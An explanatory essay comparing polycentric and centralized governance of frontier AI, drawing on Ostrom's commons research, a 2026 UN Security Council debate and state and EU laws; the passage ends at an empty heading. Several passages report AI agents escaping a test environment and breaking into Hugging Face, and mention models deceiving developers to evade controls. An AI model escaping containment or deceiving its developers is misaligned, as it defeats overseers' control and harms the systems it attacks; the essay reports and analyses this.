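# Polycentric and Decentralized Alternatives to Centralized Global AI Governance

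## What does governing AI without a single global regime mean?

Polycentric governance is rule-making by many centers that are formally independent but take account of one another, with none in overall control. For artificial intelligence (AI), the centers might include national regulators, state governments, courts, insurers, auditors, standards bodies and the people who keep software secure. Polycentric governance is usually contrasted with a centralized regime, in which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Much of the debate over the two designs concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

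Centralization comes in degrees. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, place world trade near the centralized end of a spectrum and environmental protection well toward the other end. Most trade rules fall under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members must treat one another equally. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Environmental law consists of hundreds of agreements, some of them overlapping, with separate secretariats, meetings and reporting duties. When two agreements conflict, neither has to defer to the UN Environment Programme. Cihon and colleagues call such a patchwork "fragmentation", in which institutions work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A regime complex is the related case of three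 or more international regimes that cover one issue, with overlapping members and rules that may conflict.

Counting institutions does not show whether an arrangement is polycentric. From 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. This was fragmentation, because governments were worsening a problem in one forum while trying to solve it in another. The Kigali Amendment, under which the parties agreed to cut back hydrofluorocarbons, was an adjustment, but it came nearly three decades late. Polycentric governance therefore lies toward the dispersed end of the spectrum but also needs institutions to adjust to one another, which dispersion alone does not ensure. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom built a theory of when to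 expect such adjustment. Cihon and colleagues expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and recommended watching whether the fragments organized themselves or fell short.

Governance can also be centralized at one level but not another. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* supports letting federal law preempt, or displace, American state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. This would centralize governance within one country without requiring a regulator above national governments.

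### Four objections to a global body

People who oppose a global AI regulator may be claiming that it is unattainable, undesirable, or unnecessary, or only that its job should be narrow. They often switch between these claims, though different evidence bears on each.

The argument that a global body is *unattainable* rests on politics and on how long agreements take to negotiate. States took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs; the Uruguay Round, with 125 parties, needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues, who collected these figures, add that negotiations over a new technology go badly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when private industry knows much more than governments do. Both conditions hold for AI.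 Powerful states may also demand weaker terms in return for joining. Negotiators removed most legal obligations from the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could accept it without Senate approval.

The claim that a global body is *undesirable* would apply even if every state were ready to join. A single institution gives lobbyists a single target, and its mistakes apply everywhere. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's struggle to reform its own procedures in the 1990s. They do not treat either example as decisive. Powerful companies and states can also capture a decentralized system, because they can afford to send people to every meeting and smaller parties cannot. Sunset clauses or periodic renegotiation can also make a central body less rigid.

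Calling a global body *unnecessary* means claiming that other institutions will do the job. This is the most ambitious of the four claims because it requires evidence that dispersed institutions can cope with both ordinary cases and the worst ones. The difficulty of getting a treaty does not support the claim, since a global body may be both necessary and unattainable.

Finally, some people want a hybrid design in which an international body does a short list of tasks and decentralized institutions do everything else. Cihon and colleagues mention AI-enabled cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and large-scale computing hardware as subjects that a central body could handle. People who hold this view agree with the centralizers that a global body should do some tasks, and disagree only about how many.

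### One case through the institutions

Decentralized governance uses five kinds of instruments. Public regulation sets legal duties within a territory. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it. Insurance puts a price on that liability in advance. Private standards define good practice and audits check for it, and both often apply across borders. Shared defensive technology makes attacks less likely to succeed, whoever launches them.

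Suppose a frontier developer tests a new model before release and finds that the model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. A criminal could use it to break into hospitals and power grids, but the software's maintainers could also use it to find and repair the flaws first.

A national regulator could require the developer to report the finding, and could delay the release or restrict it to vetted customers. Few regulators have these powers today, but some developers have asked for them. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for government power to block models that present unacceptable risks (Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements tied to what a model can do (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI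 safety rules*, 2026). A regulator's order binds companies within its jurisdiction, but not a developer abroad whose model has reached the same ability.

A court would normally get involved later. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue, and a judge would have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care given its own test results. The prospect of paying damages should make the developer more careful beforehand, provided it expects to be found out and has the money to pay.

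An insurer has to consider that lawsuit before it happens. It could charge more for a general release than for a restricted one, or refuse cover until the developer limits access. An auditor would rerun the developer's tests and report whether the developer's account is accurate. Both need an agreed way to measure the danger. A standards body would provide one by defining a "serious" flaw and specifying how much time, money and expert help the model gets in the test. But if the shared test misses something, the regulator, the insurer and the auditor may all miss it, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

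Software defenders would want early access to the model itself so they could run it on the code that hospitals and power grids depend on, fix the flaws they find, and send out patches before attackers get comparable tools. Similar work already has official support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

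The institutions can interfere with one another. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said that his staff had used a Chinese model to defend themselves because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A rule that stops criminals from using a model to find security flaws may also stop their victims from using it for defense. In a polycentric system the regulator would learn this from the defenders and change the rule.

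A global authority would replace much of this bargaining with a decision. It would set one danger threshold, license and inspect developers, and allow or forbid the release everywhere. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That agency's inspectors check nuclear sites. A global authority for AI could prevent jurisdictions from competing to be lenient, but if it drew the line between attackers and defenders in the wrong place, the mistake would affect everyone. Inspection would also be difficult. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, whereas outsiders can barely see into the data centers where developers train frontier models.

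### The Security Council debate of September 23, 2026

Governments and companies argued over these designs in public at a ministerial meeting on AI that France convened as president of the UN Security Council. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council heard briefings from Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

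The United States rejected global control outright. Kratsios said that sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people would secure a prosperous future, not a global regulator. He warned against letting international dialogue drift toward global governance, and wanted bodies like the Council to share best practices so that countries could build their own capacity. He said American representatives would legislate for Americans and advised the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." In terms of the four claims, he called a global regulator undesirable and unnecessary. American opposition also goes some way toward making one unattainable.

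China's position is harder to classify. A Chinese-language report by the state news agency, Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), says Ambassador Fu Cong asked for the UN to be the main channel of global AI governance and for a framework with broad consensus to be created early. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Yet he insisted that each country may choose its own AI technology, products and services, and attacked exclusive blocs that force others to take sides. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that China again asked for a central UN role at another Council debate on November 24. A "main channel" could be a forum where states align their rules or an institution that can overrule them, but Fu's insistence on free national choice suggests he meant a forum.

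American allies wanted more global governance of AI than Washington did. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the task to regulating atomic energy.

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of the AI companies as pleading with the UN to set controls on their own technology. Their detailed requests were more modest. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share information about vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country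 could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems, so that states could check one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying states of serious incidents. Of these proposals, verification is closest to the work of a global inspectorate. Neither man's proposals, as Xinhua reports them, include a world licensing office, and both sets would fit a hybrid design. Both men also run companies that such rules would bind. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, though he said independent experts had confirmed the AI behavior that prompted them.

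The American position resembles polycentric governance in having many centers of authority and none above the others. The two differ in what happens when the centers disagree. Suppose that an American regulator clears the flaw-finding model and a European one judges it too dangerous. If each state legislates only for its own people, both decisions stand, even though criminals can use the model from America to attack a hospital in Europe. The developer can also engage in forum shopping by choosing the jurisdiction most favorable to it. In a polycentric arrangement, the two regulators would exchange test results, and each would have to answer the other's findings. Insurers and auditors would notice the dispute, and whichever regulator had made the mistake would have some reason to correct it. Sharing best practices allows such correction but does not require it.

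In practice, the United States does not keep entirely to separate rules. At a summit in the same week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with first talks planned for November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The channel creates no authority over either government, but it can carry a warning from one to the other in time to change a decision. This is a small form of mutual adjustment between the two states that matter most here.

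### Prevention, coverage and speed

Most of what governments regulate permits trial and error. If a company sells a faulty product and people are hurt, courts can compensate them and legislators can tighten the rules. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm so large or irreversible that nobody can compensate for it or correct it afterward. Any arrangement for governing such risks, central or dispersed, must therefore allow someone to stop or restrict a dangerous model based on tests and forecasts, before it causes harm.

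Such an arrangement also needs *coverage of every relevant actor*, meaning everyone able to cause the harm, including those unwilling to cooperate. If nine developers restrict access to their models that find software flaws and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, attackers will use the tenth. A global body can have the same gap, although the gap is often used to argue for creating one. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. A treaty without the United States would not have bound the developer whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and a treaty weak enough for the United States to sign might have done little to constrain it.

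When a risk moves fast, the arrangement must also deliver *action within days or weeks*. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack counts about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or more than two a minute on average. The eleven years of the Kyoto Protocol show how long states take to create a regime, so they are not quite a fair measure of how fast a centralized regime could respond to such an attack. A standing body to which states had already delegated emergency powers might act within days. Many decentralized institutions are slow too, and a lawsuit can easily outlast several generations of AI models.

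The three requirements also conflict with one another. A small group of like-minded states can move quickly because it excludes states that are hard to reach agreement with. Universal membership includes those states, but usually leads to delay or weaker rules. Defenders may patch a flaw within hours, but the patch protects only the hospitals that install it. A regulator can hold back a model before it hurts anyone, but only within its own borders. A court can make a developer pay for harm after it happens, provided there is still someone to compensate.

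## Why did the Ostroms expect overlapping authorities to work?

The Ostroms argued against an older theory that people who share a problem cannot solve it by themselves. This kind of problem, called a collective-action problem, arises when people decide separately whether to make sacrifices whose results affect them all. A farmer who pumps less from a shared groundwater basin bears the whole loss, while every other user gets part of the benefit. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) traces the theory to two writers of the 1960s. Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will overgraze and ruin it. Mancur Olson argued that people free ride, enjoying what others provide, because each contributor makes a sacrifice while the benefits spread across the group.

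Game theorists formalized the argument by assuming that players know the outcome of each combination of choices, choose independently and at the same time, cannot communicate, and have no central authority to enforce agreements. If the players meet once, or a fixed number of times, the theory predicts no cooperation. Many analysts concluded that an outside authority must set the rules, monitor behavior and punish violations, and that a problem with global effects therefore needs a global authority.

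Ostrom accepted that the prediction follows from the assumptions, but she doubted that they described most real groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, investigators keep the two suspects apart so that they can't coordinate. Fishers who use the same lake can talk, and they will probably meet again next season.

### The definition of 1961

In the 1950s many scholars thought that metropolitan areas had too many governments. Critics called the mix of small, medium and large units chaotic, and reformers wanted to replace them with a single government for each area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren answered the critics in 1961. Elinor Ostrom quotes their definition in *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), the published version of her Nobel lecture. A polycentric arrangement has "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other." Whether the centers act independently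 in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from case to case. The three wrote that the centers can behave coherently and predictably, and may be said to function as a "system," to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, sign contracts and cooperate, or "have recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts."

The definition therefore doesn't imply that overlapping authorities will work, and it leaves room for a central authority. A court, for example, can settle a dispute between two American cities over a river without running either city. Vincent Ostrom later wrote that independent units adjust to one another "within a general system of rules." Michael McGinnis, a political scientist who worked with the Ostroms for decades, includes the same phrase in his own definition in *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (McGinnis 2016). He notes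 that the Ostroms' followers disagree about where the order comes from. Paul Dragos Aligica emphasizes low costs of entry and exit, which let people leave institutions that serve them badly. McGinnis sees a larger role for higher authorities in coordinating the rest, even with some coercion, though he warns that too much coercion may do harm.

### Water, police and shared resources

Elinor Ostrom's early research concerned a groundwater basin on the California coast, where users had pumped out so much water that seawater was getting in. The users, who included private water companies, city utilities and oil companies, dealt with one another at monthly meetings of a private water association, in court, and in the legislature, where they sought a special district to replenish the basin. Other studies of California's water industry in the 1960s also found that public and private agencies organized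 supply productively without a clear hierarchy. These case studies show that such arrangements can work, but not how often they do. The basin's users could also turn to a court and a legislature, which states in dispute over AI cannot do.

Ostrom reports three reasons why many governments could serve an area well. Small and medium-sized cities kept better track of performance and costs than large ones. Dissatisfied residents could move. Small communities could buy a service from a larger producer and change the contract if they disliked the result. Moving works differently when the job is regulation. A resident who moves to a town with worse policing bears the consequences, whereas a frontier developer that moves to a lenient jurisdiction leaves much of the added risk with other people.

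The police studies of the 1970s had a stronger design because they matched similar neighborhoods within a metropolitan area, some served by their own small department and others by a large central one. Ostrom and her colleagues did this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. On multiple indicators of service, none of the researchers found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones. Ostrom's team then studied 80 metropolitan areas. Departments rarely duplicated each other's services to the same citizens, and the most efficient departments produced more with the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with fewer.

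That result covers direct services to citizens, such as patrols. For radio communication and crime laboratories, which serve other police rather than the public, areas with few producers were more efficient. The Ostroms' evidence therefore supports splitting some tasks and pooling others. Testing frontier models is probably more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling, because it requires scarce experts and expensive equipment, and the results are useful well beyond one town.

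To study shared natural resources, the team screened more than 500 published case studies for the small set with enough detail, and coded 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Eleven of the fishing groups had no organization, while the other 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed, 18 performed well. Of the 12 that government agencies managed, the lecture gives the share that performed well as both seven systems and "40 percent", but seven of twelve is 58 percent, so the size of the farmers' advantage is uncertain. Research in Nepal gives firmer evidence that farmers' systems do better. After controlling for environmental differences, Wai Fung Lam found that farmer-run systems were in better repair, delivered more water to the farmers at the far end, and were more productive. Farmers' systems also performed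 better in a later database of 229 Nepalese systems.

Ostrom had hoped to identify the particular rules that made some groups succeed, but those rules differed from place to place. She found broader regularities among the arrangements that lasted:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its legitimate users;
- rules that suit local conditions, and that most of the people affected can help to change;
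- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
- penalties that start low and rise with repeated violations;
- fast, cheap ways to resolve conflicts;
- a government that recognizes the users' right to make rules;
- several layers of organization where the resource belongs to a larger system.

A review of more than 100 later studies found that two-thirds of them supported this list.

Laboratory experiments let Ostrom and her colleagues change one condition at a time. In each, eight people divided their tokens between a private market with a fixed return and a shared resource. A player with *e* tokens who put *x* of them into the shared resource earned

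*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) · *F*(*X*),

where *w* is the private return per token, *X* is the group's total investment in the shared resource, and *F*(*X*) is what the resource yields in all. Players divide the yield in proportion to what they put in. A player who adds a token takes a larger share, while the damage from overuse falls on all eight. Selfish players should each invest 8 tokens, making 64, although the group would earn far more with a total of 36.

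Players who could not communicate did even worse than the theory predicts. After ten rounds, the experimenters let groups talk face to face. Promises were not binding, and players later learned only the group's total investment, not who had cheated. Talking still raised joint earnings substantially. When players could pay to fine one another but could not talk, they fined so often that the fines cost more than the group gained. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible return, after subtracting the fines.

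An experiment in Colombia compared letting people talk to each other with imposing a rule from outside. Villagers who depended on forests decided how long to spend harvesting. In five villages they could talk after the opening rounds, while in five others the experimenters imposed the ideal limit on harvesting time. Villagers under the limit had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected each round and faced a private penalty for exceeding it. They harvested more than those who could talk. The result is evidence against weak outside enforcement, which a global AI body with few inspectors might offer, but it does not show how talk would compare with a strict and well-funded inspectorate.

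### From local commons to the climate

The atmosphere is a much larger commons than any of these. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) began by arguing that an enforceable treaty would take a long time to negotiate, and that doing nothing until then would maximize the risk for everyone. Cutting emissions also brings benefits at several scales. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city that reduces pollution has cleaner air. People therefore have a self-interested reason to make some of the cuts, whereas the conventional theory assumed that all the benefits were global.

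People will accept short-term costs if they trust that most others are complying, and Ostrom thought such trust easier to build in small and medium-sized groups linked by networks of information. Members can monitor one another, which helps them maintain that trust and find out who is cheating. Many jurisdictions can also try different policies and compare results. Larger units still have a role in her account, because they can deal with non-contributors and local tyrants and pay for major scientific research. She called an international treaty vital, and her proposal was for what to do while the search for one continued.

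Ostrom's evidence of progress was weaker than her evidence from villages. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels, ten states had joined a carbon market for power plants, and about 12,000 industrial plants took part in the European Union's carbon market. But the mayors' pledges don't show that emissions fell. She cites a 2% fall in European carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2005, but the European market opened only in 2005, so it can explain little of that fall. Ostrom acknowledged that all these efforts had not yet produced a major global reduction.

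She also listed five faults. The first is leakage. A factory that faces strict rules in Europe may move its production, and its emissions, to a country with none. The second is inconsistent policies, which may prevent a company from selling a clean technology widely enough to recover its investment. The third is inadequate certification. One study of 93 projects in the Clean Development Mechanism, which awards credits for cutting emissions, found that in most cases the consultants who approved the projects lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. The fourth is that companies gamed the credits. Almost 30% of the credits on the market came from destroying a single by-product of refrigerant manufacture, and producers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. The fifth is free riding. She saw that many governments and companies were increasing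 their emissions without any plan to reduce them.

Only some of these faults count against dispersed governance. The worst examples of bad certification and gaming arose under the Clean Development Mechanism, which was created by a global treaty, the Kyoto Protocol. Leakage and free riding are stronger objections. Leakage usually cancels only part of a cut in emissions, but it could cancel all of the protection if safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that its level depends on whoever contributes least.

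### What later studies found

*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviews 179 empirical articles published by 2020 and examines 112 of them closely. McGinnis was one of the reviewers, so the assessment comes from people broadly sympathetic to the idea. Water and climate were the most common subjects. Many case studies found that polycentric arrangements improved the use of resources or the ability to adapt, often provided that the centers had effective ways to coordinate. Others found the arrangements ineffective or harmful. The review pools climate policy with water, forests and fisheries, so it does not settle whether Ostrom's climate strategy cut emissions.

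The drawbacks were common enough to take seriously. At least a dozen studies associated polycentric governance with higher costs of negotiating and coordinating. At least eight found weak accountability, seven found a risk of excluding marginalized groups, and four found openings for powerful actors to manipulate the system. Nearly a dozen found that polycentric governance gave people opportunities to experiment and learn, the advantage its supporters stress most. But according to at least five, experimentation does not happen automatically and depends on links between the people involved.

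One study in the review found that polycentric governance worked well when policies clashed between levels of government, such as national and local, but less well when a problem crossed jurisdictions at the same level. National AI regulators, such as those in Washington and Beijing, are at the same level, so the finding bears directly on relations between them.

Baldwin and colleagues admit that there is not yet enough evidence to explain why some systems succeed and others fail. Researchers tend to choose cases that interest them, and most of the studies cover two years or less, which is far too short to test whether a system learns or decays. The few longer studies suggest that decay often starts when people stop changing the rules in response to experience. In Maine's lobster fishery, fishers could modify rules in response to results. Nova Scotia's fishery had weaker feedback of this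 kind, and its governance declined over time. On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, small, unintended changes accumulated until they made governance worse. A comparison of two water systems over several decades found that the attitudes of political elites could reshape the same kind of institutions for better or worse, so an arrangement can keep all its committees and agencies after they have stopped correcting one another.

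### Do the conditions hold for AI?

In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) apply the framework to AI, with particular attention to autonomous vehicles. They observe that regulators at state, national and international levels were considering new rules with little idea of how their efforts could reinforce one another. They recommend nested governance, especially among the United States, the European Union and China.

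The Ostroms' theory is harder to apply to frontier models than to vehicles, which suit it unusually well. A crash happens in a known place, usually with witnesses. A city that restricts unsafe cars makes the streets safer for its own residents, and regulators elsewhere can learn from its mistakes before many people are hurt.

Repeated contact is the condition that frontier AI meets best. There are few leading developers, their executives know one another, and the United States and China have planned talks on AI. All of them can communicate, which made a large difference in laboratory experiments. But irrigators expect to share a canal for many years, while a company or state that expects to gain a decisive lead has less reason to care whether its rivals will trust it afterward. The group also has no clear boundary, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight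 model, and nobody can recall them. The users of such a model may number in the thousands and never meet.

Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders see little of what developers train and use internally. Complete transparency may be unnecessary, since Ostrom's laboratory groups cooperated without seeing individual choices. However, they did receive an accurate group total after every round. Nobody publishes the equivalent for AI, such as a reliable count of the models that can find serious software flaws. Until someone does, a developer that holds back must largely trust its rivals to do the same.

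For ordinary harms, restraint often brings local benefits, as insulation does. A developer that fixes a faulty product keeps its customers and avoids lawsuits, and one that secures its models protects its own computers. These benefits shrink as the harm grows and spreads. If a developer delays a model that criminals could use against hospitals, it loses sales while hospitals around the world gain, and the delay may protect no one if a competitor releases a similar model. The incentives in that case are close to the ones Olson described.

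Learning by trial and error also requires errors that people can survive. The irrigators Ostrom studied could repair a canal after a bad season, and a city can abandon a failed energy scheme. AI has produced survivable errors too. The July break-in at Hugging Face did damage, but companies and governments could still study it and change their safeguards. Polycentric experimentation can help with catastrophic risk only to the extent that smaller failures come first and resemble the large one, and nobody can guarantee either condition.

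Learning also takes time. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, calls attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature. It argues that diverse, decentralized efforts fit the technology better because governance has to respond rapidly as risks emerge. A small agency can change a test faster than a treaty conference can. But the system learns only when other agencies notice the change, judge it and copy it, and in the long-run studies that takes years or decades. Technical defenders may be able to learn within the few days that the Hugging Face attack lasted, but legislatures and courts cannot.

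Finally, the 1961 definition allowed for central mechanisms to resolve conflicts when mutual adjustment failed. A state regulator and a developer in the United States can take a dispute to court, but an American and a Chinese regulator who disagree about a model have no tribunal with authority over both. McGinnis describes three stages of polycentric governance. In the first, many centers have overlapping jurisdictions. In the second, they adjust to one another, and in the third, they produce an overall order that works at every scale. He judged in 2016 that global governance fell well short of the Ostroms' ideal. Today's international AI governance has reached his first stage, and the planned talks between Washington and Beijing are an early attempt at the second.

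## Do many regulators protect against one regulator's mistakes?

A regulator can err by clearing a dangerous model or by blocking a harmless one, and a single world regulator's mistake would apply everywhere. If Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing decide separately, a bad rule governs only one territory, and better results elsewhere may reveal the mistake. A company that wants lenient treatment also has to win over several agencies instead of one. This argument from diversity requires regulators to differ but, unlike the Ostroms' theory, does not require them to cooperate closely.

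Cihon and colleagues observe that a dispersed system collapses only if all its institutions break or stop innovating at once. A flagship global body that fails in public may discredit later and better proposals, and one that survives without achieving much can obstruct them. They list the brittleness of a central body and the slowness of treaty-making together as one of six considerations in choosing between central and dispersed governance. Their comparison of trade rounds is weaker evidence of slowness than it appears, because the longer round had more than six times as many parties. The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules also favors dispersal, because a reluctant power may join a modest scheme after refusing a comprehensive one. Some scholars credit the American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate with obtaining non-binding commitments from countries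 that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

A central body has more influence over states and can maintain a staff that looks ahead for new risks. It is also more efficient, because dispersed institutions must each hire scarce machine-learning experts and hold their own meetings, which civil-society groups struggle to attend. This burden on civil-society groups weakens the claim that many regulators are harder to capture than one, because a large company can afford to lobby every agency and its critics often cannot.

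Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping and coordination could favor either centralized or decentralized governance. Rich countries moved intellectual property in trade from a UN development forum to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, which led to the Ottawa Treaty banning the weapons. Coordination can also emerge without a central body. Scattered trade agreements coalesced into the WTO, but this took decades.

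### Independent and shared errors

Suppose that five regulators examine every new model, that each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and that any one of them can stop the release everywhere. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the flaw is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 0.03%. A single regulator would let through one dangerous model in five, while the five together would let through about one in 3,000.

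Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five rely on the same flawed test, in which case they all miss. If each regulator's overall miss rate stays at 20%, the rate *q* at which it misses the rest of the time must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, so *q* is about 11%. The chance that all five miss becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.10002,

or about 10%. This is more than 300 times the earlier figure, although each regulator, taken alone, is exactly as reliable as before. Anyone who checked their records one at a time would notice no difference.

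In the second case, adding regulators hardly helps. Two regulators would both miss 11% of dangerous models, and fifty would all miss 10%. Using a different test helps much more. If one of the five switched to a test that also missed 20% of dangerous models, but whose errors were unrelated to the others', the share missed by all five would fall to about 2%.

The calculation also assumes that one regulator's objection is enough to block a model everywhere. If each of the five regulators independently blocks 5% of harmless models by mistake, at least one will block a given harmless model about 23% of the time. If an objection applies only in the regulator's own jurisdiction, a dangerous model can still cause harm across borders when any one regulator clears it. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of the five clears a dangerous model is 67%.

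### European, American and Chinese rules

The three largest rule-makers, the EU, the United States and China, use different methods. The EU regulates an AI system as a product that must undergo a conformity assessment before sale, while the United States regulates conduct and enforces its rules afterward, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). China requires algorithms to be registered and oversees systems throughout their life, according to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that a system that meets European technical standards is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, whereas China's national standards are mandatory. Methods this different are unlikely to fail in the same way. Similar language can hide the differences. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of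 official policy texts, found that the three share terms but apply them through different procedures and enforcement.

Some of the diversity among regulators has yet to take effect. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties concern sensitive uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than frontier models as such, so the delay matters more for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. It also means that nobody can yet compare the results of the EU's checks before sale with those of American enforcement after the fact.

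Within the United States, legislators have copied one another. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, complaining that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

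Copying weakened the New York bill in some respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines. But New York also improved on California's law by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 uses New York's deadline and adds independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Each legislature borrowed a structure and changed parts of it, much as supporters of state experiments would hope, but had hardly any results to guide its choices.

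The states could also all make the same mistake in the parts of their laws that they copied. All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If someone builds a dangerous model with fewer, none of the three laws will cover it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above a tenth of that amount, so EU regulators might still catch it.

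The definition of an incident creates a similar gap. Under the amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, a "critical safety incident" must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the July break-in at Hugging Face, so if the act had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if its agents' behavior met that exception. Future of Privacy Forum finds that the other state laws also require actual harm for most incidents.

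California and the EU are less likely to share such gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarizes a study by Gomez and colleagues, which found that California's harm categories "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in EU law. This difference also makes the two regulators' records hard to compare, because an incident that counts in one place may not count in the other. New York and California will produce more comparable figures because their definitions are nearly the same, but that similarity also means they can expose fewer of each other's mistakes. Regulators could keep their records comparable and still catch each other's mistakes by sharing a format for reporting incidents while designing their own tests.

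Measurement has barely begun. From 2028, the New York office that administers the act must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and recommend changes to the law. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, though the office may share them with other government bodies. A count of incidents will not show whether the act prevented any. The same companies offer the same models in New York, Texas and Paris, so if a developer becomes more careful to satisfy one regulator, people under the others benefit too. That is good for safety, but it leaves researchers without an unaffected group for comparison.

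New York also lacks the kind of veto that the calculation assumes. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it need not publish its assessment of a new model until it deploys the model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the higher fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. The act forbids such a developer to operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership and contact details, not whether the model is safe.

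### Evidence on regulatory competition

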